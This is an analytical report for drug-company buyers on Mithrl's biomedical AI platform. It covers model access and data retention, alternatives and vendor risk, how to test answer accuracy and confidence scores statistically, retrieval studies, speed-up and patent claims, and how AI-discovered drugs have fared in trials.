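Biomedical researchers can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and costs the same. On a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards. A company with vetted access only to Opus may therefore give up little performance on that kind of work.

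Since June, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention on its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements and those who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Using Mithrl inside a private cloud doesn't avoid this requirement. For now, eligible customers can still use Fable 5.2 with zero retention. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic mentions an interim exception only for some customers in its cybersecurity program, so a drug company should assume that its Mythos requests will be kept for 30 days.

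Anthropic plans to solve this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers will be able to keep the monitoring records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems will look for misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff, without Anthropic's employees reading anything. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases this autumn and was still working on support for third-party products. It therefore matters who holds the contract with Anthropic, because if Mithrl does, its customer's own vetting and retention terms may not apply.

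OpenAI, by contrast, has previewed a system that monitors safety without retaining eligible business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A router that supports both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could send the most confidential questions to whichever company has the better data-retention terms.

For these reasons, it is essential to record the exact model version. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* advises research teams to record model identifiers, times and fallbacks, and to repeat important analyses. A log that omits fallbacks could attribute an answer to Fable that Opus 5 wrote. An upgrade can also make a system worse at biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse risky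 tasks. Models can also become temporarily unavailable, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did this year, so a company should have a tested substitute.

### Other ways to get such a system

The quickest alternative is to connect a general or life-science model directly to the drug company's data. Claude can search Benchling, a widely used electronic lab notebook, and link its answers to the original entries. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) introduced an app with more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors. The app runs on a laptop or a company's computing cluster and keeps a history of how it made each output. A small biotech with one drug program and tidy data should probably try this approach first. It would still have to grade its evidence and reconcile its sample names, and it would depend on a single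 AI company's models.

That company may also be a competitor. Anthropic reports in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) that it has research partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and has started its own drug programs, some for rare childhood muscular dystrophies. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. A drugmaker working in the same disease area may still prefer a layer like Mithrl's, which would let it change models without rebuilding everything else.

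Biomni, a research agent from Phylo, is open source, so a company can inspect and change its code. More than 7,000 laboratories use it, according to a16z, a venture capital firm that invested in Phylo. The paid version, Biomni Lab, adds security, traceability and managed workflows. Biomni suits a company with good computational biologists, who can use the open code to fix it when it fails.

Helical turns biological foundation models into repeatable workflows, according to SiliconANGLE. That makes it closer to a simulator than to Mithrl's evidence store, so a large company could reasonably buy both. Health Tech Digital's *Helical raises $10M for virtual AI lab that operates at pharma scale* says Helical works on programs at top-20 drugmakers and is expanding its own team of deployed engineers. Perceptic, which traces claims to their sources, competes more directly with Mithrl than Helical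 does.

A company could also build its own system. Five engineers at $250,000 each would cost $1.25 million a year, about 15 times the $83,000 that Fable would cost with caching in the earlier example. A top-20 drugmaker can easily afford that, and it would keep control of its data, its evidence rules and its choice of models. Keeping the team together is harder, and a half-documented system whose builders have left is worse than a bought one. A company of that size would probably do best to own the evidence records and access controls and buy the parts that change fastest, such as the agents. Mithrl hasn't published its prices, so a smaller company would have to ask for a quote to find out whether its system costs less than five engineers.

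### Keeping the evidence if Mithrl closes

Sonali De Rycker, a partner at the venture firm Accel, told Kahn that platforms like Perceptic's can become "almost a new source of truth" and push older databases into the background. This makes them more useful, but also much harder for a drug company to do without. Mithrl's new money should last until around the end of 2028, but if a company submits a safety study with an IND in September 2029, American laboratory rules require it to keep the study's records until at least September 2034.

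If Mithrl went out of business, the customer would probably still have the files, because Mithrl-1 runs in the customer's environment, but might not be able to use them. The customer would need Mithrl's software to read a graph stored in a private format and the formula to recalculate a confidence score, and licences for partners' datasets might end. American bankruptcy law generally lets a customer keep using software it has licensed, but doesn't oblige anyone to maintain it.

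A drug company's contract with Mithrl should require a regular export in an open format. The export should include the saved workflows, the log, and every statement with its source, the exact sentence it came from, its dataset, score history and model version. The company can also ask Mithrl to deposit its source code with a third party, who would release it if Mithrl closed. Once a year, the company should pick 20 old answers and try to trace them back to the original experiments with Mithrl's software switched off.

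## Testing whether the answers are correct

Mithrl reports that experts rated its answers 0.96 for scientific correctness when the software used its own knowledge system, and 0.60 when it didn't. It also says the Biomedical World Model returns 16 times more primary evidence per answer. These figures appear in a DevCuration article that Simplify reprints. Mithrl hasn't disclosed how many questions it used, who wrote them, who rated the answers or what scale the raters used.

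In an April webinar, Mithrl named transparency, traceability and reproducibility as the requirements for trustworthy scientific AI, but software can meet all three and still give wrong answers.

### What the figures could mean

The scores of 0.96 with the knowledge system and 0.60 without it could be the shares of answers that experts judged correct, or they could be average ratings, such as 4.8 and 3.0 out of 5. If they are shares, 40% of the answers without the system were wrong, but if they are average ratings, most of those answers may have been partly right.

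A score can depend more on the marking scheme than on the model. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on two versions of HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.2 scored 90.9 on one version and 46.5 on the other, which has more criteria and deducts points for errors. The benchmark's own ideal answers scored only about 47 on the stricter version.

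The 0.60 is surprisingly low for a frontier model. GPT-5.2 got 90% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Mithrl's questions may have been much harder or its raters stricter. The questions may also have been about private data the model had never seen, in which case a large gain was almost guaranteed. If the model had no way to search the literature, part of the 0.36 gain would come from adding any search tool, which a drug company can get elsewhere.

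The 16-times figure measures the quantity of evidence. If an ordinary answer cites two papers, Mithrl's would cite 32. At five minutes per paper, a scientist would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to check them instead of 10 minutes. Mithrl hasn't said what it counts as primary evidence, or whether ten papers that reuse one dataset count as ten.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had medical experts check the sources that two models cited after a literature search. On average, OpenAI's GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per question. Yet 95.2% of its statements that cited an irrelevant passage were true, compared with 97.1% of those that cited a relevant one. Because a correct answer can have irrelevant citations, a buyer should score correctness and citations separately. For citations, the useful measures are the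 share that support the sentence they follow and the share of important findings that the answer includes.

### A test a buyer could run

The questions should come from scientists who have never seen the evidence base, because someone who has browsed it will tend to ask questions it can answer. They should write down the correct answers and the marking criteria before any system replies. The correct answer to a few questions should be "nobody has tested this." OpenAI's benchmark *LifeSciBench* is a good template for the criteria because its expert-written marking guides cover reasoning and use of evidence as well as the conclusion.

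The company then tests the same model version on each question in three ways: alone, with an ordinary literature search, and with Mithrl's system. Comparison with the ordinary search shows how much of the gain comes from Mithrl's evidence. The log should record any safety fallbacks. An eligible company could also try GPT-Rosalind, which left research preview on 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

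Some questions should have answers that became known only after Mithrl collected its data and the model's training ended. The company's own unfinished experiments are an ideal source of these questions. If the evidence base stays frozen while an experiment runs, asking about the result tests whether the system can predict it. Once the company adds the result to the evidence base, asking again tests whether the system uses new evidence.

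*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes a way to test a model's answers using clinical guidelines that have changed. The model receives the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline, the old recommendation alone, or only the topic. The prompt never includes the new recommendation. A drug company could do the same with one of its findings that a later experiment overturned.

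A model can sometimes guess an answer that postdates its training. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models about 13 drugs that the FDA approved in 2026, after most of the models had been trained. Without any search, the models matched about 84% of the drugs to the right condition, mainly because official drug names contain clues, such as the ending "-penem" for a family of antibiotics. For pivekimab sunirine, whose name doesn't reveal the rare blood cancer it treats, the models were right once in 12 attempts. Questions about a company's internal compounds avoid this problem if the compounds have only code numbers.

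The raters mustn't know which system wrote which answer. They would immediately recognize an answer with sixteen times more evidence as Mithrl's, so one group of raters should see the text without citations and another should check the citations. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, split 149 physicians in a similar way and showed all answers in the same format and in random order. All four tools did better on accuracy when their answer was the longer of the two being compared, so a buyer should also limit the length of answers.

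At least two raters should mark each answer. Their raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who each approve 96% of answers at random will agree 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If these raters agreed on 95% of answers, κ would be only 0.35. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study agreed about three-quarters of the time, but a weighted version of κ was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five criteria. On the fifth, how easily a reader could verify the answer, it was 0.09. If κ is this low for a buyer's raters, they should discuss some practice answers and tighten the criteria before marking the real ones.

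Using AI models as the only raters would be cheaper but risky. Feng and colleagues had three frontier models judge the same comparisons as the physicians. The models generally chose the same best tool as the physicians but ranked the rest differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a correlation of −0.20 with the physicians'.

### How much 50 questions can show

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Mithrl's scores were shares of 50 questions, with 48 right answers with the knowledge system and 30 without it. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

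(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.87 to 0.99 with the system and 0.46 to 0.72 without it. The simpler textbook interval for the share with the system would run from 0.91 to 1.01, but a share can't exceed 1.

The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the ranges account only for chance in which questions were selected. If Mithrl chose topics that its evidence base covers well, the score on a customer's questions could be far below 0.87.

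Both set-ups answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question is better. In this example, the system would have corrected 18 to 20 answers and spoiled at most two that had been right. Detecting a smaller gain takes more questions. If the system corrects 14% of all answers and spoils 4%, for a net gain of 10 points, a buyer needs about 140 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

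An average rating needs a different method, because the Wilson formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. The company should calculate the gain on each question and the standard deviation of those gains. With an average gain of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.3 over 50 questions, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.28 to 0.44. If three people rate each answer, the company should average their ratings first and use a sample size of 50 rather than 150, because a bad answer will probably get three low ratings.

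### Checking the confidence scores

Mithrl attaches a confidence score to every hypothesis. To test the scores, the company groups the answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. The numbers below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, if the scores are accurate | Actually right | 95% interval for the true share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 29 (58%) | 44–71% |
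| 80% | 50 | 40 | 31 (62%) | 48–74% |
| 95% | 50 | 47 or 48 | 41 (82%) | 69–90% |

The 60% scores look fine, but the 80% and 95% scores are too high, since both stated values lie outside their intervals. A scientist using this system should treat "95%" as roughly 80%, and "60%" and "80%" as about the same.

A small group of answers can't show whether the scores are accurate. If only ten answers had a score of 80% and six were right, the confidence interval would run from 31% to 83%, which still includes 80%. Even accurate scores may not help anyone decide which hypothesis to pursue. For example, a system could give every answer a score of 60% and be right 60% of the time.

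### Experiments on retrieval and knowledge graphs

Several research groups have compared models with and without outside evidence, and most found smaller gains than Mithrl reports. Kim and colleagues used 200 medical questions and gave each model the 16 best-matching passages from a large collection of medical sources. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. With the passages, the share of GPT-4o's responses with no factual errors fell by 6 percentage points, or 12 responses. Because that number is small and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual, this is weak evidence that retrieval does harm, though better evidence that ordinary retrieval didn't help much.

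They then added a filter for irrelevant passages and had the model rewrite its search query. GPT-4o's scores rose by 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest of five question sets. It did not improve on the other three, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten sets of questions. Averaged over the seven sets with open-ended answers, the largest gain from retrieval was 1.18 points. The main score for those sets measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so it would barely distinguish "trametinib raises GPNMB" from "trametinib never raises GPNMB". The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, and the smaller Llama model did worse with retrieval on those questions too. The clearest gains came on questions written from PubMed papers when the models could search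 PubMed abstracts.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru connected four GPT models to PrimeKG, a public biomedical knowledge graph, instead of ordinary documents, and asked them 150 to 200 MedQA questions. No model's score changed by more than 3.4 points. They then built a graph of invented drugs and diseases, and the same method raised the scores from about chance to nearly 100%.

Both work on the graph database used in the study, so the failure on public data is more persuasive than the success on invented data, where the graph was certain to contain the answer. In another test of 80 questions, pasting the source text into the prompt also gave 100%. The graph needed only half as many calls to the model, so its advantage may be more in cost and traceability than in accuracy.

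Their pilot shows the risk of judging a system by a sales demonstration. On eight questions, the graph appeared to raise the weakest model's score by 25 percentage points, or two questions, and lower the strongest model's by 12.5, or one question. The pattern disappeared in the full test.

Smaller models seem to gain more from knowledge graphs. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) reports that a graph improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on both question sets tested. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026) also found gains on some tasks, but the broadest single graph lowered most models' scores, probably because it added irrelevant relations.

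| Model | Questions and type of evidence | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MedQA, public graph | 92.7% | 92.0% | Mandarapu and Kunkunuru |
| GPT-5.2 | Invented facts, graph containing them | 21.3% | 100% | Mandarapu and Kunkunuru |
| GPT-4o | Responses with no factual errors, ordinary retrieval | 68% | 62% | Kim and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedMCQA exam questions, improved retrieval | 52.8% | 64.8% | Kim and colleagues |
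| Llama-3.1-8B | Three multiple-choice sets, PubMed abstracts | 82.8% | 80.9% | Nourbakhsh and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku | Multi-step questions, combined graph | 0.61 | 0.63 | *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Multi-step questions, combined graph | 0.46 | 0.57 | *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs* |

### Whether better models shrink the gain

A knowledge system can help only where the model would otherwise be wrong. If a model gets a share w of questions wrong on its own, and the system corrects a share r of those but spoils a share s of the right answers, then

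gain = w × r − (1 − w) × s

If Mithrl's scores are shares of questions answered correctly, the model alone got 40% wrong and the system added 36 points, so it must have corrected at least 90% of the wrong answers. If a newer model got only 10% wrong and the system still corrected 90% of those, the gain would fall to 9 points, or to about 7 if the system also changed 2% of the right answers to wrong ones.

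*Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) found that the relative gain from outside sources tended to shrink as models grew. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the stronger models in the study, still improved on every set of questions, and harder questions benefited more. On Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's invented facts, the gain didn't shrink, because none of the models could have known the answers. It was 75 points for the weakest model and 79 for the strongest.

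Comparisons of finished products have also had mixed results. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru cite a *Nature Medicine* study by Vishwanath and colleagues in which three frontier models beat two clinical tools that use retrieval. Feng and colleagues found the opposite with OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. Using 620 real clinical questions, they scored each tool by how often physicians preferred its answer minus how often they preferred a rival's. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.

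OpenEvidence supplied those questions from its own users and sent out the surveys, which may have favoured it. Its lead on accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench. The study also compares whole products, so it can't show how much of the lead came from retrieval and how much from writing answers the way physicians like.

Frontier models have improved since these studies. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 22 points above its predecessor. That benchmark tests scientific work rather than recall of published facts, but the jump shows how quickly a baseline like Mithrl's 0.60 can go out of date.

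The gain on published biology will therefore probably shrink, but the gain on a customer's unpublished experiments should last, because no public model has trained on them. A buyer should report separate scores for the two kinds of question and repeat the test whenever it changes models.

### When an outside analyst agrees

Aurion Biotech tested Mithrl's data analysis by giving the same dataset to Mithrl and an outside consultant. In a testimonial on Mithrl's site, an Aurion director says that Mithrl delivered "concordant results" in under a week, while the consultant took months. In Mithrl's *Single-Cell Analysis* (2026), the chief executive of an unnamed cell-therapy company describes a similar comparison with human bioinformaticians, who reached "the same insights" as Mithrl. Aurion also develops a cell therapy, so these could be two accounts of one test.

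The consultant's agreement with Mithrl is better evidence than a customer's general satisfaction, because the consultant could have contradicted Mithrl. But neither account defines "agreement". If two analysts each list 400 changed genes out of 20,000, and 300 genes are on both lists, the overlap is far more than the eight expected by chance. A quarter of each list would still differ, and the company's best target could be in that quarter.

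Agreement can also come from a shared error. Both analysts might use the same outdated reference genome, treat cells from one animal as independent samples, or favour the explanation everyone in the field expects. Suppose each is right about 80% of yes-or-no findings. If their errors are independent, a finding on which they agree is 94% likely to be right. If instead a shared error makes both wrong on 15% of findings, and each is still right on 80% overall, that probability is only 83%, and the consultant's months of work would have added little confidence.

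Some benchmarks have the same weakness. Anthropic notes that BixBench grades models on whether their conclusions match those of scientists, who can be wrong too.

A company can avoid the problem by using data with a known answer. It could take RNA counts from untreated samples, divide the samples into two groups at random and raise the counts of 100 chosen genes in one group. It would give the files to Mithrl and the consultant without telling them which genes it had changed, then count how many of those genes each found and how many others each reported by mistake. With real data, the findings on which Mithrl and the consultant disagree are the best ones to check in the laboratory, because at least one of the two must be wrong.

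## Measuring whether drug programs gain

A system can give correct answers without helping a drug program, for example if the answers arrive after the team has decided or only confirm what the team already planned to do. Mithrl's claims of benefit are about the speed of analysis and decisions, one partner's savings and its customers' patents. It hasn't published the data behind any of these claims.

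### Faster analysis and faster decisions

In April, Adarsh wrote that Mithrl had made customers' analyses 8 to 2,000 times faster, with an average of 32. A 2,000-fold speed-up turns six weeks into half an hour, which is possible if the data had spent most of that time in a queue. The gene-therapy company's speed-up, from 8 to 10 weeks down to less than one, could be near the bottom of the range.

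Adarsh doesn't say what kind of average he used. If one analysis ran 2,000 times faster and 82 others ran 8 times faster, the mean speedup would be 32-fold. But if all 83 had originally taken the same time, the total time would have fallen only about eightfold. A buyer should ask for the median, or for total hours before and after.

Mithrl has also used the 32-fold figure to mean different things. On its home page, the figure was the average speedup for the whole cycle between experiments, of which analysis is only a part. In September, the company said partners had made some program decisions "up to 32 times faster", according to the DevCuration article that Simplify reprints. That is a maximum, so the typical gain could be much smaller.

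After an analysis is done, people still have to discuss the results before making a program decision, such as whether to drop a target, and somebody has to approve the next round of spending. If the committee responsible meets on the last Friday of each month, results that arrive on the 3rd and the 20th get a decision on the same day.

One partner calculated that it had saved tens of thousands of hours and millions of dollars. The two figures may well describe the same saving. At 2,000 working hours a year and Ganesh's figure of $250,000 a year for a chemist, 20,000 hours cost $2.5 million. Mithrl hasn't said what period the estimate covers or how the partner made it. The saved hours are worth money only if the partner hires fewer people or uses the time to do something valuable.

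### What a 32-fold speed-up does to a 60-day wait

If analysis takes A of Adarsh's average 60 days between experiments, and the software makes it s times faster, then

new wait = (60 − A) + A / s

If analysis takes 20 days and becomes 32 times faster, the new wait is 40 + 0.6, or about 41 days, which makes the cycle 1.5 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer engineering, which says that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took.

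| Days of analysis in the 60 | Wait after a 32-fold speed-up | Gain | Limit, if analysis took no time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 54.2 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 20 | 40.6 days | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 30 | 30.9 days | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 48 | 13.5 days | 4.4 times | 5 times |
| 60 | 1.9 days | 32 times | None |

For a customer whose 60-day cycle includes 20 days of analysis, an eightfold speed-up in analysis would shorten the cycle to 42.5 days. After that, the customer would gain more from ordering materials earlier or booking the sequencing machine in advance. A 2,000-fold speed-up would save only about 15 hours more than a 32-fold one. For the whole cycle to become 32 times faster, the figure on Mithrl's home page, analysis would have to take up all 60 days at a 32-fold speed-up, or 58 of them at a 2,000-fold one.

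In its 2024 seed announcement, Mithrl estimated that scientists spend up to 80% of their time on data analysis and administration. The 48-day row shows what would happen if analysis alone took 80% of the wait. But Mithrl's figure is a maximum, includes administration, and measures working hours rather than calendar days. The two measures differ because a scientist can analyse one experiment while the cells for the next are growing.

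If the six years from idea to IND consisted entirely of cycles like the 20-day example, the software would cut that time to about four years. That would roughly meet Adarsh's aim of getting there "50% faster", if he means one and a half times the speed rather than half the time. But faster RNA analysis does little to speed up the last part of the work, which includes making enough of the drug for animal safety studies, running those studies and writing the application.

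### What a patent filing shows

Mithrl's customers have filed more than six patent applications on discoveries that its platform contributed to, according to the September account. In April, Adarsh called them patents, said they came in 11 months and stressed that the customers owned them entirely. They were probably still applications, because the US patent office often takes two years or more to examine one.

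Filing a patent application takes a written description and a fee. To get the patent, the company must also convince an examiner that the invention is new, useful, not obvious, and described well enough for others to reproduce it. Obviousness could be a particular problem for ideas that software assembles from published papers. If the company in the earlier example tried to patent the use of trametinib to raise GPNMB on thyroid tumours, the examiner could cite the 2016 report of a similar effect in melanoma cells.

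A granted patent isn't evidence that a drug works, because the patent office doesn't require successful trials in patients. Patent claims can also be invalid even when the drug works. Amgen's antibody against PCSK9 lowers cholesterol well, but in 2023 the US Supreme Court struck down Amgen's patent claims to a whole class of such antibodies because the company hadn't taught others how to make them all.

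Mithrl also hasn't said how many customers filed the patent applications, or how many they would have filed without its software. Six would be a lot for a small biotech but very few for a large drugmaker. Most US applications become public 18 months after the first filing. If the 11 months ended in April 2026, most of these should be public by October 2027, and a buyer could then ask Mithrl for the application numbers and read the filings.

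### Who the inventor is when AI helped

Only a human being can be an inventor under US law. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) tells examiners to use the same test whether or not AI played a part. The test is conception, which means the inventor had "a specific, settled idea" of how to solve the problem. A broad aim or a plan for further research isn't enough.

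The office regards AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. It may generate ideas, but the person named as inventor must still have conceived the invention. Examiners should reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. The previous guidance, from February 2024, used a three-part test for joint inventors to judge a person's contribution. That test now applies only when two or more people worked on the invention.

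Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the Patent Docs website, point out that both versions rest on the same case law. The office has told examiners to be more flexible, but a court would still apply the old precedents, so a company may find its patent easier to get than to defend.

Suppose Mithrl's software proposed trametinib, the dose and the treatment schedule, and a scientist only approved them. A competitor could argue that nobody at the company had conceived the treatment. The scientist would have a much stronger claim to have conceived it if the software had returned only the melanoma result and the scientist had worked out the rest. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document what people contributed. A complete log of questions and answers would do this, but it would also help the competitor if it showed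 that the software had generated most of the treatment plan.

### Checking the 90% and the $2.6 billion

Adarsh uses two common figures for the whole industry: 90% of clinical candidates fail, and a new medicine costs $2.6 billion.

A 90% failure rate is a fair round number for drugs that enter clinical trials. In 2019, Andrew Lo's group at MIT estimated that 13.8% of drug programs entering Phase 1 end in approval. A later study by the trade group BIO, covering 2011 to 2020, found 7.9%. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists the FDA's rough pass rates as 70% for Phase 1, 33% for Phase 2 and 25% to 30% for Phase 3. Multiplied together, these leave 6% to 7% of candidates before FDA review. The success rate is lower for cancer, one of Mithrl's main areas, where BIO found that only about 5% of drugs were approved.

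The $2.6 billion comes from a 2016 study led by Joseph DiMasi of Tufts University, which used confidential data on 106 drugs from ten companies. About $1.4 billion was money the companies spent, including on failures. The other $1.2 billion was the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, at 10.5% a year. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public filings on 63 drugs and got an average of about $1.3 billion and a median of about $1 billion, also counting failures and the cost of capital, so $2.6 billion is a high estimate. Faster research could reduce the $1.2 billion in forgone returns, but only by shortening the years before trials.

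### Speed against better selection

Raising the success rate of clinical candidates from 10% to 12% reduces the average number a company needs for one approval from ten to 8.3. If trials cost an average of $100 million per candidate, that saves about $167 million per approved drug.

Speed has a value too, because money that arrives sooner is worth more. Suppose an approved drug is worth $2 billion, discounted to the day its candidate enters trials. The expected value of a candidate on that day is

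success rate × $2 billion − $100 million

A candidate's value is $100 million at a 10% success rate and $140 million at 12%. At a 10% discount rate, starting trials two years earlier multiplies the value of the candidate with the 10% success rate by 1.1², to $121 million. Better selection therefore adds $40 million, about twice the $21 million gained from speed, although this example leaves out the extra late-stage trials that more successful candidates would need.

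The value of reaching trials two years sooner depends on the candidate's chance of success. At 5%, roughly the rate for cancer drugs, the expected value is zero, so the earlier start adds nothing. Below 5%, the expected value is negative, so an earlier start means that the company, on average, loses money sooner.

David Shaywitz, a physician who writes about drug development, reports a similar result in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). He and his colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate, and found that better clinical success had the most effect, especially around Phase 2. By the FDA's figures, raising the Phase 2 pass rate from 33% to 40% would lift the overall success rate by a fifth.

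Some evidence suggests that information available at the start of a drug program can help predict whether it will succeed. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drug mechanisms with support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. Mithrl's software is supposed to find and weigh such evidence. But drugmakers can already look up much of the genetic evidence in free databases, so Mithrl would have to improve on what they can find there.

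No customer could tell from its own approvals whether the software had slightly improved its selection of drug candidates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 10% to 12%, a customer would need about 3,800 clinical candidates selected with the software and 3,800 selected without it.

### How drugs found with AI have fared in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI found or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Several such drugs are in late-stage trials, and some have failed.

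| Drug and developer | What AI contributed | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, Nimbus and Takeda | Helped select the molecule | FDA review | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo |
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 | Change in lung capacity in Phase 2a: up 98.4 mL on the top dose, down 20.3 mL on placebo |
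| GB-0895, Generate Biomedicines | Improved an antibody | Phase 3 | Main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| REC-4881, Recursion | Matched an existing drug to a disease | Phase 1b/2 | Median 43% reduction in polyps |
| REC-994 and REC-2282, Recursion | Matched existing compounds to diseases | Dropped in 2025 | Disappointing |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | Found the target | Stopped | Got no further than Phase 1 |

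Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has the strongest results. It blocks a protein called TYK2, as does Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, which is already on sale. In a direct comparison, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14% on deucravacitinib, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, gives the figures as 36.5% and 13.9% in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

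It is unclear whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against an already known target. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

Rentosertib fits the label better. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, by blocking a protein called TNIK. A trial found an encouraging difference from placebo of about 119 mL in lung capacity, but it lasted 12 weeks and had only 71 patients, split among placebo and three dosing schedules. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had entered Phase 3. That trial will follow about 320 people in China for a year, with main results expected around October 2029.

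*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have succeeded more often than usual in Phase 1, but that this advantage may not last into Phase 2. In the first systematic count, in 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed Phase 2, close to the industry average, but only ten molecules were counted. The 95% interval for four successes out of ten runs from 17% to 69%, so the true rate could be well below the industry average or well above it.

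### How optimists and sceptics read the results

*AI Meets IPF*, written by rentosertib's developers, describes the drug's trial as the first promising Phase 2a result for a drug whose target and design both came entirely from AI. Recursion (2026) told investors that its loop of predictions and experiments helps it "move faster" and improve its "decision quality". In *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the investor Vince Hankes comparing today's drugs to aeroplanes designed by hand. Fiona Marshall, Novartis's head of biomedical research, thinks AI could eventually take five years off discovery, but that companies can't use algorithms to bypass human safety trials.

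Shaywitz and his co-authors call the evidence of AI's clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". They argue that much AI work goes into finding molecules because data for that task are plentiful, while most drugs fail for reasons that are much harder to model. A result in one cell type at one dose may not hold in a patient, or even in another laboratory. Drug research has also adopted earlier advances, such as genomics, without becoming clearly more productive overall.

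The sceptics also point to the money. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reported that by September 2025 investors had put more than $18 billion into over 200 companies that use AI to speed up drug development, and that funding was falling. The claim that funding is falling is out of date. Venture investment in AI drug companies peaked at about $1.8 billion in 2021, and Isomorphic alone raised more than that in May 2026.

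Trial results lag years behind the technology used to find the drugs. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so its results reflect the tools of that time. Current models are much stronger, but most drugs found with them this year will not have Phase 2 results until the 2030s. The lack of an approval so far and a possible zasocitinib approval in March are therefore both weak evidence about how well today's AI works.

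The results are even less informative about Mithrl, whose software doesn't design molecules. Adarsh says customers use it to find targets, to find biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or of a response to treatment) and to sort patients into groups. The nearest comparisons are drugs for which AI chose the target or the disease. Verge found the target for VRG50635, a failed treatment for the nerve disease ALS, by analysing RNA from patients' tissue, which is close to what Mithrl's customers do. Of the existing compounds that Recursion matched to diseases, two failed and one, REC-4881, had a promising result. It blocks MEK, as trametinib does, and reduced precancerous growths in people with an inherited bowel condition. But the trial is open-label, so patients and doctors know who is taking the drug.

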